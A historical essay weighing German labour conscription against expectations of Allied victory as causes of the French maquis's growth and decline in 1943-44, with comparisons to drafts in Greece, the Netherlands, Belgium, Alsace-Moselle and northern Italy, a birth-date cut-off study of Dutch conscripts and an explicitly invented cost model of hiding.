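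Speer and Bichelonne, Vichy's minister of industrial production, agreed that French factories would take over making shoes, clothing, furniture and other consumer goods from German factories. Speer hoped to employ a million people in France this way and release a million Germans for arms production. Bichelonne said that Laval had expressly forbidden him to discuss labour, but he then pointed out that the plan could not work if Germany kept taking French workers at the same rate, and Speer agreed.

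Their solution was the protected factory, or *S-Betrieb*. Spina dates the decision to 17 September 1943 and writes that it covered firms producing at least 80 per cent of their output for the occupiers. Speer remembered it as covering all French production, and said both men knew it would make recruitment for Germany almost impossible.

Recruiters could not take anyone from a protected factory, and a man who had already received his call-up could legally avoid going to Germany by finding a job in one. The German armaments ministry was helping to organise this. In March 1943, a drafted metalworker in Lyon who failed to get a medical exemption had to choose between going to Germany and hiding. By October, he might be able to work for Germany in a factory near his home, with wages and ration cards.

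The two ministers had the maquis in mind. When Speer asked whether France could supply enough labour, Bichelonne replied that it could, provided people were not running away into the woods for fear of deportation. One of Speer's officials repeated this to Sauckel at a later meeting, whose minutes are in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. Sauckel had complained that the protected factories worked like a suction pump, and the official answered that they were meant to.

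### Sauckel and the quota of 1944

Sauckel was willing to have French people work for Germany in France. In June 1943 he had asked Hitler for a million more workers there, as well as 500,000 to be moved to Germany, and Hitler had approved, according to the trial transcript published by Harvard Law School Library. He complained that Speer's promise had ruined the transfers to Germany. His agents reported hearing in every prefecture that nobody needed to go to Germany any more. On 1 March 1944 he told a meeting of German war-production officials that a protected factory was simply one "protected against Sauckel".

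Hitler would not choose between the two men. Speer's notes in Mazal Library's *Extract from Fuehrer Conference of 1-4 January 1944* (1944) record that Hitler wanted both more production in France and more French workers in Germany. He thought the second aim could help the first, because the threat of being sent to Germany would push people into the protected factories.

On 4 January 1944 Hitler told Sauckel to find at least four million new workers in the occupied countries that year, without taking any from the arms plants there. According to the minutes, the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Allocation of Labor 1944* (1944), Sauckel promised fanatical determination but no particular number. He said success depended on how many German police he was given, and Himmler replied that extremely few were available. Back to Normandy, a website on the Normandy campaign, puts France's share at one million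 people between 1 February and 31 December, or about 90,000 a month. That was roughly three-quarters of the monthly rate during the mass departures of early 1943.

Vichy issued a new labour law on 1 February and two others aimed at employers and officials who obstructed the draft. The Pittsburgh Press' *Enslavement plot by Nazis charged* (1946) reports French prosecutors' description of a German plan to conscript men from 16 to 60 and women from 18 to 45 across the occupied countries. Sauckel claimed that he had argued with Laval for five or six hours before Laval agreed to threaten officials with death if they sabotaged the draft. Sauckel said that if the French still did nothing, the Germans should make an example of somebody and, if necessary, hang a prefect or a mayor.

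These threats produced very few workers. By Speer's account, 33,000 people went from France to Germany in the first half of 1944, out of a planned 500,000. Sauckel's own report for those months, which Harvard Law School Library reproduces, has the same figure and counts the north of France separately, with Belgium. Vichy and the Germans officially suspended forced departures on 23 June.

Speer exaggerated his part in the fall in departures. He told the court that they had dropped from between 80,000 and 100,000 a month to 3,000 or 4,000 after the agreement. But the higher figure fits the spring of 1943 much better than the summer. About 185,000 people left between April and July, or about 46,000 a month, so the rate had halved before he and Bichelonne made their agreement. Speer conceded that the growing resistance movement had contributed to the drop.

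### The size of the maquis

Historians put the maquis at about 25,000 men in the summer of 1943. Fabrice Grenard, the biographer of Guingouin, estimates 25,000 to 40,000 for that autumn. One estimate for the beginning of 1944 is 41,000. Michel Brault, the head of the Resistance's maquis service, reported about 48,000 to London on 14 February, and Chemins de mémoire gives scarcely more than 50,000 for the spring. Grenard estimates about 100,000 for June 1944.

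Brault's total is not quite comparable with the others. He counted both young men who had rebelled against the STO and men of all ages who had given up trying to live a normal life, and some of these men may not have been in camps. He was also asking the Allies for support, so he had no reason to choose a low number.

The winter losses are difficult to reconcile with this series. If the maquis had 40,000 men in the autumn and lost between a quarter and half of them, only 20,000 to 30,000 would have remained. To reach 41,000 by the new year, it would have needed at least 11,000 new recruits in the coldest months. Perhaps most of the losses came in January and February, after that count. Or the counts may be too rough to compare, since the bands survived by hiding their numbers. The growth between spring and June is large enough to be clear even if the counts are quite inaccurate, but the change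 over the winter is too small for that, so Spina's estimate of losses is more useful for that period than the totals.

### Why men left over the winter

At least five things could have emptied the camps that winter, and several of them reached the same men in the same weeks.

The fall in the demand for labour should have affected the camps before the snow did, since the protection of factories began in September. Camp C3 in the Vercors took in nobody between October and December, as one would expect if the draft had been supplying its recruits. But men already in the camps had little reason to leave for a protected job while the police were still looking for them.

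Vichy's offers of amnesty removed that obstacle for some. The offers and the factories probably depended on each other, because very few evaders would have accepted an amnesty if it meant being sent to Germany. With most transfers suspended, an evader who went home in December had a fair chance of staying there. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the amnesty from that of the lower demand, and it may not make sense to try.

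Cold and hunger would have driven men out of the camps whatever the labour offices did. Spina calls the winter a hard one, and many of the men were living in forestry huts and mountain farms normally used only in summer. But men who left the camps did not have to surrender. Some may just have joined the many evaders on farms, where they could sleep indoors and eat better. They would then have dropped out of the maquis totals while still evading the draft.

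Police attacks drove some men away from the maquis but could keep others in it. The German operations in the Ain in December and February scattered camps. Some of the men missing by the spring were presumably dead or in prison. Raids also frightened the villagers who supplied food. But a man whose name the police had found during a raid had less chance of going home safely, which gave him a reason to stay.

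The last possible cause is disappointment with the Allies. According to Chemins de mémoire, all the maquisards hoped that the landings were imminent. At Christmas they were still waiting, and the Allied armies in Italy were stuck south of Rome. A maquisard could be certain that Germany would eventually lose and still decide that he could not stand another three months in a hut.

The best clue for separating these causes is who left. Cold, hunger and raids affected everybody in a camp, but Spina writes that men who had come only to escape the STO were often the first to go home and accept an amnesty, so their original motive evidently made a difference. Many of them probably had less conviction than the others, but they also had somewhere to go. A Jew or a Spanish Republican had no amnesty to accept, and a Resistance organiser on the run from the Gestapo could not go back to his old job. If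 the evaders left sooner because only they could leave, the winter losses depended less on belief in the cause than on what awaited each man outside, which is close to what the coercion explanation predicts.

### The recruits of spring 1944

The maquis began growing again in the spring. The new labour law is an obvious possible reason, since it exposed more people to the draft when Sauckel was demanding a million workers. Vichy was also listing men born in 1924, who were turning 20 that year. Some of the new arrivals were surely fleeing a summons, as earlier recruits had.

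Spina thinks the prospect of fighting in the Liberation attracted the spring recruits more than the wish to avoid the STO, and the figures support him. Departures from France were averaging about 5,500 a month, a small fraction of the rate a year earlier, when the maquis had been much smaller. A man who only wanted to stay out of Germany would have been safer in a protected job or on a farm than in a maquis camp, and gendarmes were no longer searching very hard for evaders.

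Meanwhile, the camps had become more dangerous. German troops crushed the maquis on the Glières plateau in March 1944. *Resistance on the Eve of D-Day* (2024), a chapter in a history of the French armies in the war, treats this defeat as a warning that Allied planners ignored. They had played down how vulnerable mountain strongholds were and how hard it would be to reinforce one quickly with weapons and paratroops. Many of the recruits who went to the camps in April and May did so even though they had heard that men were dying in the mountains.

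Their motives differed from those of the men who joined in 1943 partly because the maquis had changed. The Allies made their largest arms deliveries in the spring and summer of 1944, when supplying the Resistance became part of their strategy. Officers and sergeants from the army that Vichy had kept until November 1942 were training the men. Someone who wanted to fight a year earlier would have found only a few old revolvers and spent much of his time cutting firewood, so he might sensibly have stayed at home until he could be armed. The wish to fight may therefore have been fairly common already in 1943, but practical to act on only later.

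Some of these people had been preparing while still living at home. Across France, the Resistance set up what Chemins de mémoire calls "civilian companies" and standby groups to reinforce the maquis when needed. Their members kept their jobs and ration cards. Many may have had protected work or been too old for the draft, so a labour quota would not have prompted them to join the maquis.

They also make the figure of 100,000 for June 1944 hard to interpret, because the Allies landed on 6 June. A man who left home on 7 June knew that the Allies were ashore, so he faced a different choice from someone who had joined in April.

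The share of draft evaders must have been falling by then. Spina writes that they were an absolute majority of maquisards in 1943 and perhaps still in 1944, and that they remained the core of the movement through the summer. But by his count only 40,000 to 50,000 evaders ever joined a maquis, and some of them had gone home over the winter, so they can't have made up more than half of 100,000 men in June. But they had been there longest, and camps full of newcomers needed people who knew the paths and the farmers.

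### An untidy experiment

This sequence suggests that the draft brought many young men into the maquis in 1943 who would otherwise have stayed at home, that some of them left once they could do so safely, and that the approaching landing brought in others in the spring of 1944. The maquis doubled in size that spring, when few people were going to Germany, which would be unlikely if the draft had been the only cause. The evidence is weaker for the winter than for the spring, because cold and raids could have caused the winter losses even if the quotas had stayed high.

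However, Vichy, Speer and the German military command gave up on mass deportation largely because so many people were refusing to go. The evaders of the summer had therefore helped to reduce the demand for labour and to bring about the agreement that made it easier for some of them to leave the maquis. German defeats may also have contributed. Speer told the court that refusals had increased from the spring of 1943, and that this might be connected with Stalingrad and the heavier air raids on Germany. If he was right, expectations about the war had helped to reduce the demand for labour, so the two causes were not independent.

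The threat of conscription remained after the trains had all but stopped. Hitler wanted it to continue, and nobody in a camp in November 1943 could know that Speer would prevail over Sauckel. A cautious man might have heard about the protected factories, remembered that Vichy had withdrawn the exemptions for farmers and students in June, and decided to stay in the woods. The new quota in January would have confirmed his suspicions. He would still have been hiding from the draft, although the departure figures suggest that hardly anyone was being drafted by then.

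A smaller episode shows more clearly how the threat of work in Germany could by itself drive men from their jobs. After air attacks destroyed two dams in the Ruhr in May 1943, the Germans moved 50,000 workers there from the Atlantic Wall, the line of fortifications along the French coast. According to Speer's testimony of 21 June 1946, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, more than a third of the workers on the Wall then left because they feared that they too would have to go to Germany. He does not say where they went, but he says the authorities cancelled the order as fast as they could to win back the confidence of the rest. The men who left had been willing to build German fortifications in France, or had at least put up with it, until they thought they might be sent to Germany.

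## Labour and army drafts elsewhere in occupied Europe

News of Stalingrad reached Athens, Amsterdam, Brussels and Strasbourg at about the same time as Lyon, but the occupiers demanded different things in each place. If belief in an Allied victory drove refusal on its own, refusal should have risen everywhere together. The comparison is rough, because censorship varied and the fighting in North Africa was much closer to Greece than to the Netherlands. But people's responses differed far more than the news they heard probably did.

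### Athens, February and March 1943

Crowds in Athens stopped a labour draft before it took anyone. On 22 February 1943, six days after Vichy passed the STO law, students, civil servants and war veterans began demonstrating against German plans to send Greeks to work in the Reich. Some of the protests were spontaneous, and the communist-led National Liberation Front organised others. The largest took place on 24 February and 5 March. Protesters burned records, and several people died in clashes with the police and occupation troops.

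Allied newspapers reported the story some weeks late. The Evening Post's *Greeks Give Trouble* (1943) describes a march on the labour ministry, which the Italians put down with tanks and bombs. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Widespread Riots* (1943), which relied on a correspondent in Istanbul, reports that the riots began with rumours of a decree for general civil mobilisation and that the Germans then dropped the plan. Although Allied readers liked stories of Greek defiance, it is certain that the Germans cancelled the mobilisation and that the prime minister, Konstantinos Logothetopoulos, lost his post.

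Greeks rioted while French conscripts boarded trains in record numbers. Greeks feared a general mobilisation that could reach almost any family, whereas Vichy began with little more than three year groups and exempted farmers. Stalingrad cannot explain the different reactions, since people in both countries had just heard about it. Nor can the number of people taken, because the Greek draft had taken none.

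Greeks also had more recent practice in protesting. The Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural institution, says that student demonstrations and strikes over economic demands had grown into a movement of workers, civil servants, businessmen and students. The Greek government was also weak. The wartime *Greek Hellenic Information Bulletin* reported a rumour that the previous premier, Tsolakoglou, had to resign because he would not agree to civil mobilisation. This is thin evidence, since the bulletin gives several explanations for his fall, but a government already divided over the draft would have been easier to frighten.

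Germany probably lost little by giving way in Greece. It needed French machinists and toolmakers to replace its own, but had no comparable reason to fight the people of a capital city for Greek labour.

### The Dutch army goes back into captivity

On 29 April 1943 General Friedrich Christiansen, the German military commander in the Netherlands, ordered every member of the former Dutch army to become a prisoner of war again, and protest followed within hours. The Rotterdamsch Nieuwsblad's *Geheele voormalige Nederlandsche leger opnieuw in krijgsgevangenschap* (1943) carries the text of the order. Christiansen wrote that Hitler had freed these men in 1940 on condition that they behaved appropriately towards the occupiers, and that agitators had led many of them astray. He would summon them through the newspapers, and he threatened the severest measures against anyone who stayed away or helped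 others to do so.

Most of the soldiers had never signed such a bargain. Smit (1997), in *Onder de vlaggen van Zweden en het Rode Kruis*, estimates that the army had about 280,000 men in 1940. More than nine in ten were conscripts or reservists. The Germans demanded a written promise only from the 14,400 career soldiers, seventy of whom refused and went into captivity. The conscripts went home. Nearly three years later, Christiansen told them that their freedom had been a favour.

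Anne Frank House's *April-May strikes* gives two reasons for the recall. The Germans had discovered that many former soldiers belonged to a resistance group, the Ordedienst, and they wanted the men for forced labour. Christiansen mentioned only hostile conduct. The two motives are compatible because Germany made prisoners below officer rank work in factories and on farms.

Workers at the Stork machine factory in Hengelo, near the German border, walked out the same day. The firm's telephone operator told callers about the strike and urged them to join. The strike spread through the surrounding region of Twente and, a day later, to other parts of the country. Miners in Limburg stopped work, and farmers in Friesland poured their milk into ditches, according to Europe Remembers' *Jan Eisenga*. Estimates of the number of strikers range from 200,000 to 500,000 (Werdmölder, 2023, *Eindelijk erkenning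 van de grote betekenis van de April-meistaking van 1943*).

The timing strongly suggests that the order set off the strikes. Tunis had not yet fallen, and nothing at the front explains why Hengelo went on strike on 29 April rather than a week earlier. The radio did not start the strikes either, because the Dutch government in London learned of them only on 2 May. Many strikers were women or farmers who had never been in the army. But the order threatened about one inhabitant in 36, so most people would have had a former soldier among their relatives, neighbours or workmates.

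Belief in an Allied victory may still have made people readier to act. No large strike followed when the Germans took the career officers back into captivity in May 1942. By April 1943 the war had turned against Germany, but the Germans were also threatening far more men, so either change could explain the different response.

Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague stayed mostly quiet in 1943, although a few hundred women in The Hague's postal giro office stopped work. People in the big cities faced the same order as those in Hengelo and had the same news, but they remembered how violently the Germans had broken a strike in February 1941, and this seems to have deterred them.

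The Germans proclaimed summary courts on 1 May. They executed 80 people, killed 95 others by firing on strikers, and injured 400. The strikes ended quickly. Yet by Smit's count, the Germans took back only about 10,000 former soldiers and sailors under all their measures of 1942 and 1943, less than 4 per cent of the 1940 army. The strikers may have helped to limit the recall, although exemptions for useful workers could also explain much of the shortfall.

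After the repression, the Germans still drafted Dutch civilians, announcing in May 1943 that they would conscript whole year groups for work in Germany. *Worker Displacement and Labor Market Success* (Stapper, 2024) reports that the Germans had planned to take men born from 1908 to 1925, but called up only those born in 1922, 1923 and 1924 for fear of further turmoil. The Germans withheld ration cards from these men and forbade firms to employ them.

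At least 37 per cent of the 210,500 men went to Germany, and between 16 and 19 per cent of each year group were exempt because they worked in war industries. That leaves up to 46 per cent in hiding. The true share was probably lower, because the archives Stapper uses do not record every worker. Even so, a great many men hid in a flat, crowded country. The resistance forged ration cards for them and found them places to stay, mostly in rural areas.

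### Belgium under a German order

In Belgium, the German military command in Brussels imposed compulsory labour itself, so Belgians who refused were disobeying a foreign army rather than, as in France, their own country's law. The command introduced compulsory labour in March 1942, at first for work inside the area it governed, and extended it to Germany by an order of 6 October 1942. The age limits, 18 to 50 for men and 21 to 35 for unmarried women, were nearly the same as in Vichy's law a month earlier.

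Many Belgians refused to work in Germany. The Belgian bishops publicly condemned the labour deportations in March 1943, and a secret service backed by the government in exile later lent money to support men in hiding. Even so, roughly 190,000 Belgians went to Germany under compulsion, more than 2 per cent of the population, compared with about 1.6 per cent in France.

The Dutch share was larger still. Stapper cites estimates of 450,000 to 530,000 forced workers from a country of about ten million people. These figures make it hard to argue that the Germans needed a national law to move large numbers of workers. However, they do not show that a German order worked better than a French law, because the Dutch total includes unemployed men whom the Germans had recruited earlier and others they seized in raids, and Germany held much of the Netherlands until May 1945, long after it had lost France.

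German deportation orders still depended on the cooperation of local train drivers and signalmen. The Belgian Senate commissioned *La SNCB et les déportations* (2023) from CegeSoma, the country's research centre on the world wars, to examine the national railway's part in transporting Jews, Roma, resisters and forced workers out of Belgium.

Who issued the draft law may have had more effect on how people judged those who obeyed it. Dutch workers came home to suspicions of collaboration, and most kept silent about Germany for decades. In Belgium, deported workers and men who had refused to go shared a single association, whose archive appears in CegeSoma's guide for researchers, *Forced workers (1940-1945)*. Both countries had drafted workers under German orders, so something other than the law must explain why the Dutch judged them more harshly.

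### Alsace and Moselle

Germany treated Alsace and the neighbouring department of Moselle as its own territory after 1940, so it drafted young men there into its army rather than for labour. Robert Wagner, the Nazi governor of Alsace, ordered conscription on 25 August 1942. About 100,000 Alsatians and 30,000 men from Moselle served, most of them on the Eastern Front. They became known as the *malgré-nous* ("against our will"), a fair name given that at most 2,000 Alsatians had volunteered for the SS.

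The German army draft in Alsace demanded more than any other draft compared here. A French labour conscript might spend two years in a Ruhr factory under Allied bombing, but an Alsatian had to fight in Russia for a country he did not consider his own. After Stalingrad, he had good reason to think Germany was losing and even more reason to fear the front. If the severity of the draft or the news of the war had been enough to make men flee, almost all of them would have done so.

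Most men called up in Alsace and Moselle did not refuse, largely because the Germans punished the families of those who did and could deport their parents, brothers and sisters. Nancy, which remained under French administration, is about 50 kilometres from Metz, the main city of Moselle. A young man who ignored his STO summons in Nancy mainly risked his own liberty and rations, while one who refused his call-up in Metz also endangered his family. Alsace had forested mountains and a border with Switzerland, so a shortage of hiding places does not explain the difference.

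One estimate is that 40,000 men avoided the draft or deserted once in uniform, which were quite different decisions. A man who vanished on the day of his call-up put his family at risk at once, whereas the authorities could not easily tell whether a soldier missing in Russia had deserted, surrendered or died. Desertion could therefore be safer for a man's relatives, though far more dangerous for him. In July 1944 the Soviets released 1,500 of the conscripts they held prisoner, who joined the Free French forces in Algiers.

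Other conscripts kept obeying orders, and thirteen of them took part in the SS massacre at Oradour-sur-Glane, in the Limousin, in June 1944. A French court convicted them in 1953, but parliament amnestied them within days after an outcry in Alsace. The main dispute was over how freely they had acted.

### Mussolini's republic

When Italy's armistice became public on 8 September 1943, German troops occupied the north and centre of the country and sent more than 600,000 disarmed Italian soldiers to camps in Germany. Germany also installed Mussolini as head of a new republic. In November his defence minister, Marshal Rodolfo Graziani, began calling up men of about 18 to 20 for a new army.

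Many men reported, but many of them soon deserted. They had reason to fear being sent to Germany, where the republic was training its new divisions. On 18 February 1944 the government introduced the death penalty for refusing the call-up. In some provinces the authorities also arrested parents. In April Mussolini offered a pardon to men who gave themselves up by 25 May. By then the call-ups had driven many young men into the Alps and the Apennines, where they became a main source of partisan recruits.

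The death penalty may have pushed men towards armed groups in particular. Italian evaders who hid could already be shot, so joining an armed band added less to their risk than it would have in France, where evaders usually faced arrest or deportation to a factory. Italians could also join bands that former soldiers and anti-fascists had been forming since September with weapons from the collapsing army, whereas the first evaders in the Vercors had been almost unarmed.

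The effect of the draft is harder to separate from that of the war news in Italy than in the other cases, because Allied armies were already fighting their way up the peninsula. But the Allies made little progress between December 1943 and mid-May 1944, and the partisan bands kept growing in those months as the government increased its threats. The call-ups therefore probably account for much of the growth before the Allies took Rome in June. After that, the prospect of liberation must have mattered more.

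### What varied between the drafts

| Place | Date | Who gave the order | Who was liable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | February 1943 | German authorities, working with a Greek government | Potentially most adults | Protests; the Germans cancelled it |
| Netherlands, army recall | 29 April 1943 | German military commander | About 280,000 former soldiers | Mass strikes; about 10,000 taken back, including those of 1942 |
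| Netherlands, labour draft | May 1943 | German occupation government | 210,500 men born 1922 to 1924 | At least 37% went; many others hid |
| Belgium | 6 October 1942 | German military command | Men 18 to 50, unmarried women 21 to 35 | Roughly 190,000 went |
| Alsace and Moselle | August 1942 | German governors | Successive year groups, for the army | About 130,000 served |
| Northern Italy | November 1943 | Mussolini's republic | Men of about 18 to 20, for the army | Many reported; many deserted or fled |

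The number of people threatened at once explains where mass protests broke out better than the number who eventually left does. Christiansen threatened 280,000 households on one morning, and the Greek rumours concerned nearly everybody. In the autumn of 1942, by contrast, French officials went from factory to factory with lists, so each group of workers had its grievance at a different time.

As in France, people could be able to strike without being able to hide, or the reverse. The Dutch strikers were defeated within a week, but the men who hid later that year often succeeded because someone was feeding them.

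Mountains seem to have mattered less for hiding than the history of the maquis suggests. Stapper found no regional pattern in the share of drafted Dutchmen who appeared in German records, although she could link only about a third of the records to a Dutch birthplace. Rough country was far more useful to armed bands, which needed room to train and to escape from troops. A draft could therefore lead men to hide in Friesland but to form a partisan army in Piedmont.

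### Men born on either side of 1 January 1922

Greeks, Alsatians and Dutchmen differed in many ways besides their call-ups, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the call-ups by comparing countries. Stapper avoids this problem by comparing Dutchmen with one another. A man born in December 1921 narrowly escaped the labour draft of May 1943, while a man born in January 1922 was liable. The two were practically the same age, had gone to the same schools and had heard the same war news, and it was a matter of chance which of them was liable.

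Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Stapper uses men's months of birth and their answers in the Dutch census of 1971 to estimate

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2 m_i + \beta_3 m_i^2 + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is an outcome such as employment, $m_i$ is the man's month of birth, and $D_i$ is 1 if he was born in or after January 1922 and 0 otherwise. The terms in $m_i$ allow for the gradual effect of age, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else about him. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures any sudden jump at the cut-off, which age alone should not produce. In her main estimates Stapper uses only men born within 15 months of the cut-off.

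She finds that the liable men were 0.69 percentage points less likely to have a job in 1971, when they were about 49. They earned 115 guilders a year less, about 1 per cent of the average, and were 0.64 percentage points less likely to have finished secondary school. The schooling result is fragile because it disappears when she halves the range of birth dates, and two of four false cut-offs in earlier years also produce a significant jump, in the opposite direction. Stapper still lists the study as a discussion paper.

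These figures measure the effect of being liable, whatever a man then did. Some liable men had exemptions, and German raids caught some older men who were not liable, so the effect on those who went to Germany or hid is probably larger. Stapper finds similar employment losses in towns that sent many men to Germany and towns that sent few, which suggests that hiding also damaged careers.

None of this measures resistance, because the census did not record who had joined an underground group. But the same method could measure the draft's effect on resistance if historians had a large enough register of resisters with their months of birth. Suppose that 2 per cent of men born in December 1921 had joined, and 6 per cent of those born in January 1922. The draft would account for the 4-point difference, since men born a month apart would have had similar hopes of an Allied victory. The remaining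 2 per cent would have joined for other reasons, which could include those hopes.

The jump would probably still be too small, because the Germans had announced a draft of men born as early as 1908. A man born in December 1921 could not know that they would stop at men born in 1922, so he may have gone into hiding too. In France the cut-off would be even less clear, because men slightly too old for the STO were already liable under the earlier draft law, and many of them had served in the army in 1940.

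## Weighing the demand against expected Allied victory

German demand for French workers and the prospect of an Allied victory mostly rose together between the summer of 1942 and the spring of 1944. But in four periods, one changed much more than the other, or people's behaviour followed only one of them.

| Period | Pressure of the labour draft | Prospect of an Allied victory | What people did |
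|---|---|---|---|
| June to mid-October 1942 | Rising | Still distant | Few volunteered; some drafted workers disappeared and others went on strike |
| November and December 1942 | High | Much better | Monthly departures rose by nearly half |
| October 1943 to February 1944 | Much lower | Good, but no landing in France | The maquis lost a quarter to a half of its men |
| March to early June 1944 | Low, despite a huge quota | A landing expected soon | The maquis roughly doubled |

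Until early 1944, men's behaviour mostly followed the labour draft, although cold and police raids also helped to empty the camps that winter. Only the growth of the maquis in the spring of 1944 is clearly better explained by the expectation of an Allied victory.

Opposition to the demand began before anyone had to obey it. On 14 July 1942, three weeks after Laval announced the Relève, the Resistance called demonstrations against it in 32 southern towns, and Spina writes that they drew large crowds. Two weeks later, members of the resistance movement Combat wrecked German recruiting offices in eight towns at the same hour. Charles d'Aragon, a resister who later wrote a memoir, recalled that the public did not mind such attacks, although it would not yet have accepted one on a prefecture. German armies were advancing in Russia at the time, and the exchange was still voluntary, so most of the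 demonstrators were not escaping a summons. They may have feared that compulsion would follow, or found the bargain shameful.

Some of the volunteers who had gone to work in Germany also hid in France while on leave to avoid returning. They had agreed to work for the enemy, so hope of an Allied victory is an unlikely motive. Many were disappointed with what they found in Germany, and in the spring of 1942 the Germans kept some of them there after their contracts expired.

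Good war news did not always make people feel that help was near. According to Spina, during the mass departures that followed Stalingrad, the French angrily blamed the Allies, de Gaulle and the Resistance for failing to stop the trains.

It is harder to explain where the maquis formed by the draft alone. They formed mainly in thinly populated regions with little industry and few German troops, whereas the draft took most of its workers from industrial areas. This makes sense if the draft gave men a reason to leave home, while food, terrain and the number of German troops determined where they could stay. Differences between countries fit the coercion explanation better, since the protests in Athens, Hengelo and Lyon each followed a new demand for labour.

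### The ages of resisters

Sixty per cent of the men who joined the Vercors maquis between February 1943 and D-Day were of an age to be liable for the STO, as were three-quarters of the fighters on the Glières plateau in March 1944. Across France, a quarter of all resisters in 1944 were born between 1920 and 1924. These figures, from Spina, are often the first evidence people cite for the effect of the draft.

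Figures for the share of resisters who were of draft age mean little without knowing what that share would have been if there had been no draft. Young men join armed groups in most wars, even when they do not face forced labour. Spina does not give this base rate, and he warns that resisters of draft age did not necessarily join only because of the STO.

Whether the draft generation was overrepresented among resisters depends on the comparison group. If every birth year were the same size, people born from 1920 to 1924 would make up about 12 per cent of those aged 18 to 59 in 1944, and their 25 per cent share of resisters would be about twice what one would expect. But they would make up about 28 per cent of those aged 18 to 35, so if resistance in 1944 mainly attracted people under 36, they were slightly underrepresented. The range also includes men born in 1923 and 1924, whom the law of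 February 1943 did not cover.

Prisoners of war also complicate the base rate. Many slightly older men were still captive in Germany, whereas most men of the STO classes had been too young for the army in 1940. The STO classes therefore made up a larger share of the young men still in France than their numbers at birth would suggest, at least until the labour trains took many of them away.

Changes in age over time are more informative. In the Lozère, a mountainous department in the south, the average age of resisters fell from 33 or 34 between 1940 and 1942 to 26 or 27 between November 1942 and June 1944. Greater keenness among young men would not by itself explain the fall, because it should have led them to resist from the start. But the work of resistance had also changed. A 45-year-old shopkeeper could distribute leaflets while living at home, but he was much less likely to spend a winter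 in a forest.

Spina also writes that the Resistance became more male than ever because the STO did not apply to women. Women heard the same war news, so this shift supports the view that conscription, rather than expected Allied victory, drove men to join. However, armed camps would probably have been mostly male in any case, and women who fed an evader for a year may be missing from lists of resisters.

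### Evaders and late recruits

Records of who was evading the draft are better evidence than ages. Evaders made up about 15 per cent of the members of *Témoignage chrétien*, a Christian underground movement, and 20 per cent in Libération-Nord and Défense de la France, two movements that began in the north. They were 30 per cent of a sample of 343 arrested members of the Organisation de résistance de l'armée, which former army officers had set up. At camp C3 in the Vercors, four in five members were evaders.

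The draft therefore seems to have supplied most of the men in the early camps but only a minority in the older movements. Even these percentages may overstate its effect. A student who had been printing an underground newspaper since 1941 and ignored his summons in 1943 would count as an evader, although the draft had not brought him into the Resistance. The army sample is also limited to people who were arrested, and a man without valid papers was easier to catch.

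Many late recruits had never been liable for the STO. The novelist André Malraux, who was in his forties, spent most of the occupation writing in the south. Weber recounts that Malraux turned away a contact from the Resistance, advising him to come back when it had arms and men. He left his house in the Corrèze only in the spring of 1944. Waiting until the Resistance had weapons is much as the expected-victory explanation predicts, but Malraux also had a personal motive, because he left after the Germans had arrested and deported his brother.

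Late recruits also make it hard to say how large the Resistance was. After the war, France issued 220,000 cards to voluntary resistance fighters, but Malraux later put the number of real resisters at 17,000. D'Aragon watched lorries full of maquisards parade through Albi at the Liberation and wondered whether there had really been so many. If many people on a list joined in the last weeks, the group will look more responsive to the prospect of Allied victory than those who had gone into hiding a year earlier.

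### Workers in the Rhône

Spina's figures for the Rhône come with their own base rate, since he gives the proportion of workers among everyone drafted there.

| Group in the Rhône | Workers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Men drafted | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Evaders | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Evaders who joined the Resistance | 74.5% | 25.5% |

Drafted workers were more likely than other drafted men to evade, and those who evaded were about 40 per cent more likely than other evaders to join the Resistance. As a result, drafted workers were about twice as likely as other drafted men to evade and join the Resistance.

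All these men had been called up and could follow the same war news, so neither the demand for labour nor the news alone explains why workers responded differently. Workers' union contacts and longer experience of the draft probably account for some of the difference, and farmers' sons had less need of the Resistance because many could hide with relatives. Communist workers may also have had more faith than others in the Red Army, so expectations of victory could have played a part, but the figures do not separate communists from other workers.

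### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the draft and expectations of Allied victory might have worked together. Suppose that working in Germany means 5 points of hardship a month for a man, hiding means 2, and staying at home without a summons means 1. Being caught in hiding adds another 30 points. For simplicity, assume that the police catch him only at the end of his time in hiding and then send him to Germany for the rest of the war.

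Suppose first that everybody expects six more months of war. A man with a summons loses 30 points by going to Germany. If $p$ is his risk of capture, hiding costs him on average

$$6 \times 2 + 30p = 12 + 30p$$

This is less than 30 if $p$, the risk of capture, is below 0.6, so he should hide in that case. A neighbour with no summons loses 6 points by staying at home and at least 12 by hiding, so he stays at home however sure he is that Germany will lose.

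Suppose people expect eighteen more months of war, and the only farmer willing to shelter the first man can feed him for eight. Going to Germany would mean 90 points of hardship. Hiding would mean 16 points for the eight months, 30 for being caught by the police and 50 for the remaining ten months in Germany, a total of 96. He should go to Germany, even though his summons and the hardship of a month there are the same as before.

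| Expected length of the war | Cost of going to Germany | Cost of hiding | What a man with a summons should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 6 + 30*p* | Hide if the risk of capture is below 30% |
| 6 months | 30 | 12 + 30*p* | Hide if the risk is below 60% |
| 8 months | 40 | 16 + 30*p* | Hide if the risk is below 80% |
| 18 months, with shelter for 8 | 90 | 96 | Go to Germany |

In this example, the summons gives a man his reason to leave home, and his expectations about the war affect whether he thinks he can stay hidden until it ends. If an Allied victory convinces him that the war will end in eight months rather than eighteen, hiding becomes sensible again. More shelter would have the same effect. If a farmer could feed him for eleven months, hiding would carry a penalty of 87 points, and he should hide even if he expected the war to last eighteen months. The farms that took in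 evaders in the summer of 1943 could therefore have changed men's decisions as much as news from Sicily did.

In the example, very good news can also make hiding less attractive. A man who expects only three more months of war might reasonably endure them in Germany rather than run a 40 per cent risk of capture. This depends on the risk being the same however long he hides. In practice, informers and patrols had more chances to find a man who hid for longer, so the effect would have been weaker.

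If the war is long, an amnesty that let the man leave the farm after eight months without a penalty would reduce his loss from hiding from 96 points to 66, enough to make hiding worth trying. Few evaders could have counted on an amnesty in early 1943, but the chance to leave without a penalty helps explain why Vichy's later offers attracted men who had lost their shelter or grown tired of hiding.

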